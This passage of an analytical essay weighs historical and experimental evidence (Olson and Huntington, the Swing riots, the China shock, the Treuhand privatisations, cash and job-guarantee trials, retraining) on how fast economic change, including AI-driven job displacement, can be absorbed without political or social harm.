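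The choice of cases could also mislead. Japan and South Korea are famous because they succeeded, and a comparison limited to countries that grew quickly for decades leaves out those where haste ended in disaster. In 1958 China's government launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise within a few years, and the resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. Because output collapsed, the campaign never appears in lists of fast-growing economies. The Inuit cases have the opposite bias. Researchers went to the Arctic because so many young people were dying there, while Indigenous communities that changed quickly without a rise in suicide attract less study.

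Japan and South Korea also benefited from industrialising late. They could import vaccines, sewer designs and models of health insurance along with the machines, because other countries had already found out what industrial towns needed. Britain had to discover the remedies while the damage was happening, and then spent decades arguing about who should pay for them. Countries adopting AI today are closer to Britain's position, because no earlier society has been through the change and learned which protections work.

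## Rapid change and political instability

The same party governed Japan throughout its fastest growth. South Korea's politics were much less stable. Between October 1979 and May 1980, its intelligence chief shot the president dead, a general seized power and soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju. In the early 1960s, American officials generally expected growth to stabilize poor countries, and they gave aid partly for that reason. Olson and Huntington argued that rapid change could destabilize them instead.

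### Why growth might destabilise governments

Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, argued that fast growth loosens people's ties to the class, caste, family or guild that gave them a place in society. People who get rich quickly gain economic power without the prestige and political influence that usually go with it, while those who fall behind lose their former position. Both groups may turn against the existing order. Growth also draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily.

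Fast growth can make most people poorer for a while. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (The American Interest, 2006), a retrospective that borrows Olson's title, gives his reasons: heavy investment leaves a country with less to consume, prices often rise faster than wages, and a few people may take most of the gains. Suppose five families each earn 10 before a boom, and afterward three earn 9, one earns 10 and one earns 23. Average income has risen from 10 to 12, but the middle family's income has fallen from 10 to 9.

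In studying instability, Olson looked for upheavals on the scale of the French Revolution. He excluded the constant cabinet changes of the French Third Republic and most Latin American coups because they altered little outside the government. Later evidence needs similar care, because protest, vote swings, violence and state collapse may have different causes. Olson also expected his theory to fit poor countries best, because their institutions had never needed to be flexible.

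His cases included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro's revolution, both of which had grown quickly. But he also quotes the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who blamed the Russian Revolution on the long delay before Russia industrialised, which gave social tensions time to build up. Russia industrialised late and then fast, so it fits both theories. An article in The American Interest doubts that pace explains why some countries stayed calm and others did not, and argues that growth was peaceful in Victorian Britain, and in Japan and West Germany after 1945, because it took place under clear and settled rules.

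In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington also gave institutions the main role. He argued that schooling, mass media and city life, which he called social mobilisation, raise people's hopes faster than the economy can satisfy them. People who cannot get ahead on their own turn to politics, and disorder follows if parties, courts and legislatures are too weak to handle their demands. He summarised this in three ratios:

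- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

The mathematician Neal Koblitz later ridiculed these as equations, since nobody had defined units for dividing one quantity by another. As a loose description, they differ from Olson's theory because economic development is the denominator of the first ratio, so for a given amount of mobilisation, faster growth makes a country calmer. The danger comes when participation grows faster than institutions. This is close to absorptive capacity, and it is just as easy to fit to any outcome in hindsight.

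### Slumps and financial crises

Later comparisons of countries mostly contradict Olson. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and three colleagues examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies, especially poor ones, were more likely to survive when their economies grew quickly and to collapse when their economies shrank. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) studied civil war in 41 African countries, using rainfall to isolate changes in growth that politics had not caused. They found that when growth fell by five percentage points, the risk of conflict the following year rose by half. That result is less secure, because Antonio Ciccone found no relation between rainfall and conflict in newer data.

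Both sides could be partly right if booms make slumps more dangerous. In 1962 James Davies argued that revolution is most likely when a depression interrupts a long period of growth, because people's expectations keep rising after their incomes stop rising. Olson thought Davies's account of when revolutions happen was compatible with his own theory of why they happen.

The American Interest objects more broadly that statistical comparisons can hide rare disasters. The Comet, the first jet airliner, landed safely on nearly every flight, but a few of the planes broke up in the air. Similarly, if fast growth destabilises one large country in fifty, the average will look reassuring, but that country may still start a war. This is a fair warning, but it makes Olson's theory very hard to test.

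*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the best evidence on slumps in rich countries, covering 827 parliamentary elections in 20 countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30%, for example from 10% to about 13%. The far left did not gain as much. According to their summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, compared with the five years before a crisis, anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, riots doubled and general strikes rose by at least a third.

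Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind, and severe slumps without a banking crisis did not produce the same pattern, so the speed and depth of the decline can't be the whole explanation. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters forgive a slump that follows a war or an oil shock, but not one they blame on bankers and politicians, particularly if the government then rescues the banks. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years.

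### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

New machines caused riots in at least one well-documented case. English farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent and spread across the country, often in the name of an invented "Captain Swing". By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

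Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. This difference could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, so the researchers also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew more on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots after 1830, but no more unrest before then. Using this method, they estimated that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

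That number overstates the effect of each machine, because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, dividing by nine gives about 0.7 additional riots per machine.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, which had given poor families somewhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them. The results are still useful evidence for absorptive capacity, because both measures describe conditions before the riots.

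The study compares places with more and fewer machines, but does not test whether the speed of their arrival mattered. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, and it spread faster from about 1810. The riots began after a bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an American Economic Association article, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

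Caprettini and Voth note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare since then. They point out that more recent technologies affected a smaller share of the workforce, spread their effects over a longer time, and often created skilled jobs, which threshing machines did not. Any of these differences could explain why unrest has been rare, so its rarity is weak evidence that a slower pace prevents riots.

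### Elections after imports and robots

In recent decades, people in rich countries who lost out from economic change have mostly responded by voting differently. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines American elections after the China shock. The table compares places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports, with intervals calculated from the published results.

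| Outcome | Additional change in the more exposed place, in percentage points | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–10 | +2.6 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–10 | −0.5 | −6.3 to 5.2 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–10 | +11.8 | 0.2 to 23.4 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–16 | +13.2 | −2 to 28 |
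| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–08 | +0.9 | 0.0 to 1.9 |

Republicans won more seats without clearly winning more votes, apparently because they gained in close districts while Democrats gained in safe ones. Moderates lost the most ground. Conservative Republicans did better in majority-white counties, and liberal Democrats did better in the rest. Donations from strongly liberal and strongly conservative donors grew faster in exposed districts, but donations from moderates did not clearly change. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right because many of the confidence intervals include zero or come close to it.

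They also calculate that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) conclude that she would also have won all three states if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many small influences could have decided the result. These findings therefore don't show that trade or robots caused a large shift in votes.

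*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) comes closer to measuring pace. It scored voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 on their exposure to automation. The score combined the jobs that similar people held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots that year. People with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, found that more exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

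This doesn't show that installing the same robots more slowly would have weakened the reaction. A country that installs robots faster also has more of them by the end of a given period, and the score mixes the country's pace with the person's vulnerability. The form of the reaction may also depend on factors other than pace. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects workers turned to the right partly because labour unions had declined.

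Colantone sees one reason for optimism. In an article from Bocconi University, he explained that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. At least in principle, governments could use some of the wealth these firms create to help the people and regions that lose out.

### Thirty years after the Treuhand

East Germany is a good test of whether money is enough. *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026) reports that West Germany had sent the East more than €1.2 trillion by 2004, about half of it in unemployment pay, pensions and other social benefits. Death rates fell, but the political damage lasted much longer.

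The East German state firms that the Treuhand took over in 1990 employed 4.1 million people, about a quarter of the population. East Germans held 1,032 protests between 1990 and 1993, most of them against the Treuhand's privatisations. At Bischofferode in Thuringia, potash miners went on hunger strike after a West German competitor took over their mine and decided to close it. The Treuhand's head, Detlev Rohwedder, was shot dead in April 1991. The Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, claimed responsibility, so his murder is weak evidence of how East Germans reacted.

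*Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022) links privatisation to support for the Party of Democratic Socialism, the successor to East Germany's ruling party. Between 1990 and 1994, the party's vote share rose 1.5 percentage points more in municipalities where the Treuhand had privatised firms than in others. London cites a later version of this research and attributes the party's whole rise in the East, from 11% to 20%, to privatisation. The 2022 estimate accounts for only about a sixth of that rise, though comparing municipalities would miss any resentment that privatisation caused throughout East Germany.

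The effect depended on who bought the firms. Support for the party did not rise where local managers took them over, which was almost the only way for East Germans to buy one. Hager and colleagues conclude that people resented seeing their economy pass to West Germans. The comparison isn't perfect, because managers mostly bought small firms, whose sale would have upset fewer people whoever bought them. Job losses do not seem to explain the effect, since the party gained no more from privatisation in places that lost more jobs, and people who became unemployed for the first time were no more likely to vote for it. Corruption and emigration did not explain it either.

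If Hager and colleagues are right, selling the firms to the same buyers over 15 years might have caused just as much anger. But the speed of the sales may have affected who bought the firms, since few East Germans had the savings or credit to buy a large company in the early 1990s. A slower sale would have given them more time to raise the money.

Losing a job had other political effects. *Trust we lost* (Kellermann, 2024) used long-running survey data to study East Germans who lost their jobs as the Treuhand sold and closed firms. They had less trust, less interest in politics and weaker attachment to mainstream democratic parties, in some cases up to 30 years after reunification. This is compatible with the voting results, because a person who loses interest in politics does not necessarily switch to the former communists. It also suggests that the ten-year recovery after financial crises,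 which Funke and colleagues measured in votes and parliamentary seats, could hide lasting damage to the people hit hardest.

London takes East Germany as a warning that a universal basic income might protect people's health after mass automation without preventing political disruption. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that generous benefits did not make up for losing a job or seeing outsiders take over local firms. Nobody knows how much worse the political disruption would have been without those benefits.

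### Backlash as a way of adjusting

The Swing riots were violent, but they did not bring down the government. The American and European studies found changes in votes and attitudes. The evidence that economic change topples democracies or starts civil wars comes from slumps, mostly in poor countries. None of these studies shows that a new technology, however fast it spread, caused a state to collapse.

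An electoral backlash can therefore be seen as a democracy working properly. People who lose from a change vote for politicians who promise to slow it down or share the gains, much as Polanyi's countermovement protected society from markets. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that import competition made members of Congress from both parties more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was about twice as large in competitive districts, where members were more likely to lose their seats.

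Backlash may also slow a technology directly. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that in areas where the Swing riots had taken place, farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades and patenting slowed. The published article's conclusions do not mention this, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

But the correction does not always help the people who were harmed. The Swing riots made Parliament more willing to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more property owners but not to farm labourers. Two years later, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher for those labourers. They did not get the vote until 1884.

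The American tariffs that Trump imposed in 2018 and 2019 are a more recent example. In a 2024 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, while retaliation by other countries reduced employment in farming. Support for Republicans nevertheless grew in the protected regions. Voters may have valued the attempt, or the sense that someone was on their side. Another explanation comes from Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, who theorize that economic shocks can lead people to identify with a nation or culture instead of a class, and that these people then want more protection from trade but less redistribution of income.

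Backlash can also weaken the institutions that would have to respond. Funke and colleagues found that after financial crises, governments lost votes and parliaments split into more parties, which made it harder to pass laws when countries needed them. In Huntington's terms, participation rises while institutions weaken.

Even a well-aimed political correction takes time. The steepest rise in Chinese imports began in 2001, but exposed districts did not become more likely to elect Republicans to the House until 2010. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018, years after import competition had stopped intensifying. Elections can slow a change that takes 30 years, but a five-year change may be over before the voters who object to it can influence policy.

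## Experiments with cash, work and retraining

Researchers can randomly give some people cash, a job or training and compare them with people who got none, though they can't randomly assign societies to change at different speeds. These trials test whether support raises absorptive capacity, which most of the economic models assume and the history of East Germany only suggests.

### A thousand dollars a month

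From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people and $50 a month to 2,000 others. A lottery decided who got the larger payment. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, organized the study. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income was $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

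Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who received $1,000 a month were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by similar amounts. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

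The cash did not lead recipients to better jobs, despite the hope that it would let them hold out for one. Their average spell out of work was longer, at 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but the data rule out even small improvements in pay or conditions. Nor did recipients gain significantly more qualifications. The gap in employment narrowed after the payments stopped, so there is little sign that the money pushed people out of work permanently.

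Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that cash transfers greatly reduced stress and improved food security, but these effects soon faded. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. Clinical tests also showed no benefit.

The large rise in income had no measurable effect on health over three years, which makes it somewhat less likely that lost pay alone killed the displaced men in Pennsylvania. But the participants were younger than many of those men, and most were not recovering from a layoff. Money that prevents a family from losing its house may do more for health than money added to a low but steady income. Participants also knew the payments would end after three years, so the trial can't show how people would respond to a permanent income.

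Other American trials have paid less or for a shorter time. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another paid low-income mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither found a significant effect on employment. The 19th (2024), a news site, counted more than 150 guaranteed-income programmes since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients. The programmes averaged a few hundred people each, too few to show how regular payments to everyone would affect rents, wages or local customs about work.

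### Work compared with cash of equal value

If displacement harms people only by reducing their income, a government that replaced the income could allow a much faster transition. If people also need the role their job gave them, someone has to create new roles, which takes longer than sending a payment. To separate the effect of income from the effect of work, a trial has to give some people paid work and others the same amount of money without work.

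*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared cash with paid work among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal work and many have almost nothing to do. For eight weeks, one group received about $5.30 a week for answering a survey. Another earned the same amount on average by recording their neighbours' activities on about three days a week. A comparison group received $0.60 a week for the survey.

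Work improved mental health about four times as much as cash did, on an index that included depression, stress and self-worth. According to the Joint Data Center's review of the trial, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The workers came to feel more valuable to their families, but there was little evidence that the social side of the job or its usefulness to the community explained the benefit.

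Women gained nearly as much from cash alone as from work, while men gained mainly from work, according to *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the trial. A cash programme could therefore look adequate on average while doing little for displaced men.

The refugees had lost their homes and country and had long been idle, so a few days of work may have meant more to them than it would to an office worker with friends, hobbies and a pension. Eight weeks is also too short to tell whether the benefits of a simple, temporary job would fade, as the benefits of cash did in the American trial.

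### The unemployed of Marienthal

An Austrian experiment in Marienthal tested work in a rich country for much longer. Marienthal was a factory town whose only large employer closed in the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues described the effects of the closure in a 1933 study. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job structures the day, brings contact with people outside the family, gives a person a shared purpose and a recognised place in society, and keeps them active. Research from the 1930s generally found that unemployment made people apathetic rather than politically radical, much like the East Germans who lost interest in politics after losing their jobs.

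In October 2020 the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of the town who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then found jobs with ordinary employers, mostly with a wage subsidy, while others joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, childcare and renovation. They could refuse a job without losing benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

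Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start work four months earlier. They compared the two groups before the second one started. The early starters' income was about €390 a month higher, and they felt more active and more recognised by others. They scored 0.68 on a 0-to-1 index of Jahoda's benefits of work, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. Depression, anxiety and physical health did not clearly change. The survey results come from only about 43 people, so the trial could have missed moderate effects.

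A year later, participants still scored higher than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, which suggests that the benefits lasted. But only about 30% of the people approached in those towns answered the survey, and they may not have been typical. The trial also did not compare the jobs with cash payments. Part of the improvement in the index came from less financial strain, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the work itself.

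The guarantee was not very expensive, because the government would have been paying unemployment benefits anyway. Public spending per person rose from €850 to €1,092 a month. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Most of the additional days were in subsidised jobs, but days in unsubsidised jobs also rose, from 169 to 198.

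Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared from the town. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point compared with similar towns, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs had replaced ordinary ones. But when they repeated the calculation for 25 other towns that had no programme, roughly three in ten showed at least as large a fall in total unemployment, so the programme may not have caused it. Only 112 people were eligible, and creating suitable work for each person would be much harder in a region where thousands lose their jobs in the same year.

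### Retraining after a layoff

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a US programme to retrain people who lost their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how it missed most of them. Congress created the programme in 1962, but officials approved no applications until 1969. Between 2004 and 2006, when Chinese imports were rising fast, it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Economists estimate that the China shock eliminated as many as two million jobs. Workers often waited months or years for help because officials first had to establish that imports had caused the layoff. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

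An evaluation published in 2012 estimated the program's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. It followed participants for only four years and compared them with other unemployed people, who may have differed from them in ways the data did not capture. Many participants also finished their courses during the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the first two problems. Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so two groups laid off from the same industry could have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills. Using records on about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while studying but had earned about $50,000 more than the others after ten years.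 In the places with the highest unemployment, they were also more likely to change industry or move to another area.

The yearly gain had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year, but only in states with short courses. Hyman thinks the skills taught in those courses became obsolete. Support cost about $25,000 a year for two years, including extended unemployment pay, and Hyman estimates that this spending returned between 0% and 9.1% a year. If AI made newly learned skills obsolete in five years instead of ten, the same courses could easily cost more than they returned.

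For older workers, topping up wages may work better than retraining. From 2009, the programme paid people over 50 who took a lower-paid job up to $10,000 of the difference in wages. Leibenluft reports a comparison of workers close to the age limit, which found that those eligible for the payment earned $18,000 more over four years than those just too young to qualify. The policy paid for itself. However, it depends on workers being able to find other jobs, even if those jobs pay less.

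Support may also reduce political backlash. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's finding that, in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more where officials had rejected a larger share of applications for help.

### Courses built around employers' needs

Randomised trials give better evidence for sector-based training, in which a provider works with local employers to prepare people for jobs that are in demand. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed several trials and found lasting earnings gains of 12% to 34%, mainly because participants moved into better-paying industries and occupations. One programme, Year Up, spends a year preparing young adults for work in information technology and finance. In a trial with 2,544 participants, it raised average earnings by 30%, or $8,251, in the seventh year,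 according to Social Programs That Work (2026), a site that reviews such trials. Some sector-based programmes have not produced significant gains, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, another review site.

These results probably overstate how much the same courses would help most displaced workers. The providers screen applicants, and Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24. A 50-year-old with 25 years in one occupation has more to unlearn and less time to benefit. The courses are also intensive and fairly expensive, and they work only if a nearby industry is short of staff.

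AI changes which occupations are worth training for. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took federally funded courses in the United States with similar people who got only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 to quarterly earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24. Most of the increase came from moving into less exposed occupations, which is encouraging as long as AI does not reach those occupations too.

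### Ten million people

Two forecasts from 2025 show how much pace matters for retraining. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers, or roughly 10 to 12 million people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The lower figure would mean about 10 million more people out of work than in 2025. The two forecasts involve similar numbers of workers, but Amodei's leaves much less time to help those who lose their jobs.

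Hyman and colleagues counted 1.9 million federally funded training courses between 2012 and 2024, or about 146,000 a year. If displaced workers could have every place, the system would cover the following share of them:

| Time over which 10 million people lose their jobs | Displaced workers a year | Training places per 100 displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million | 15 |
| 5 years | 2 million | 7 |
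| 1 year | 10 million | 1.5 |

Not everyone who loses a job needs retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by how well their workers could handle a job change. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median and 10.8 million are in occupations that score below it. These workers will not necessarily all lose their jobs.

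Retraining 10 million people over ten years would cost about $50 billion a year, less than 0.2% of American national output, at the $50,000 per person that Trade Adjustment Assistance cost. Finding teachers, employers willing to take part and vacancies for the graduates would be harder than raising the money, and much harder in one year than in ten.

The value of a training course also depends on how many vacancies there are. According to an abstract of the August 2025 study of AI-exposed workers, quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, the gains from training came from the most recent years, when employers were shortest of staff. The trials of cash, work and training all helped a small number of people while most other workers kept their jobs. None measured what happens when a large part of the workforce needs help at once.

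A trial of job counselling in France varied the share of young job seekers who got help in each area. Bruno Crépon and colleagues reported in 2013 that those who received counselling found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial would have made the counselling look like a success, because it would have compared the people who got the jobs with the people who lost out to them.

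## What AI has changed so far, and how fast

By December 2026, AI had not displaced the ten million Americans it would take to overwhelm the retraining system. Unemployment fell to 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The clearest change so far is among people in their early twenties, and economists still disagree about how much of it AI caused.

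### Fast adoption, shallow use

Thomas Edison's company opened New York's first central power station in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David. Swapping a steam engine for one large motor saved factory owners little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

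People have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in 2024 that about 40% of working-age Americans had used it within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached about 20% after three years, and the internet about 20% after two. By mid-2025, 46% of American adults in one survey used large language models at work (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Worldwide, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% did.

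This comparison favors AI because chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, and because it counts anyone who uses AI at all. Bick and his colleagues estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours in 2024.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, firms will need about 0.6% less labour.

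AI capabilities have improved much faster than work has changed. Between 2023 and 2024, the best score on a widely used test of software engineering rose from 4.4% to 71.7%. By 2026, leading models generally beat human researchers who had 8 to 40 hours to solve the same optimisation problems, though the models still did badly at complex debugging. The pace of improvement in capabilities is therefore a poor guide to how quickly work is changing.

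### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups.

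The study found no widespread job displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% from its 2022 level in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were later 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

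The gap is widening, but the data don't show the effect on young workers accelerating along with AI's capabilities. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year over the first 32 months and about 4.4 points a year over the next 11. The apparent slowdown may not be real, because the figures are rounded and come from different versions of the data.

Few of these young people lost a job. Firms hired fewer of them, and young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The studies of Pennsylvania steelworkers and closed car plants are therefore an imperfect guide to the harm. People who enter the labour market during a recession are a closer comparison, and they also have higher death rates decades later.

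They also face competition from older applicants. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, when American entry-level postings were 7.5% lower than a year before. Workers with at least three years' experience sent 76% of the applications for entry-level jobs, and those with more than ten years sent 30%.

### How much of the gap AI caused

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Their best evidence that AI played a part is that job losses among young workers occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Young workers also did worse in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, which AI reproduces well. Higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously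 produce this pattern, and the gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

The main reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall in young people's employment concern education and timing. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and hiring of graduates may have weakened for other reasons. In the researchers' main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 1. The adjustment may remove the effect of those other causes, or it may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of work graduates do.

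*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022, which it argues is too early for ChatGPT to have started the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some trends diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. They reply that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was not just a return to normal.

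The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that better data processing made the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring more sensitive to their choices of method. Those estimates produced the headline figures of 13% and 16% in earlier versions.

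Two studies of new graduates seem to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, although this made the unemployment rate nearly two points higher. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

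Both could be right. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop also counts as employed. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced some young people's chances of a good first job, but they do not establish how much of the 19% gap AI explains.

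### Layoffs, pay and enrolment

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 for the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from the same period of 2025. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, more than in the preceding months. They blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026), and many of the employers that did so were insurers and makers of consumer products, not technology companies.

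*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Challenger counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI between January and November, up 160% on the year before, and 214,218 since it began counting them separately in 2023.

These numbers depend on what employers choose to say. A company may blame AI rather than admit that it hired too many people, and another may automate without mentioning it. Announcements also make change look more sudden than it is. In November Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, but it plans to take until 2030.

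Workers report many more job losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion they connected with AI. Three per cent of about 160 million workers is 4.8 million people, more than 20 times Challenger's count. But the 3% represents fewer than 40 respondents, and they may not have known why their employer let them go, so the true figure probably lies between the survey estimate and Challenger's count.

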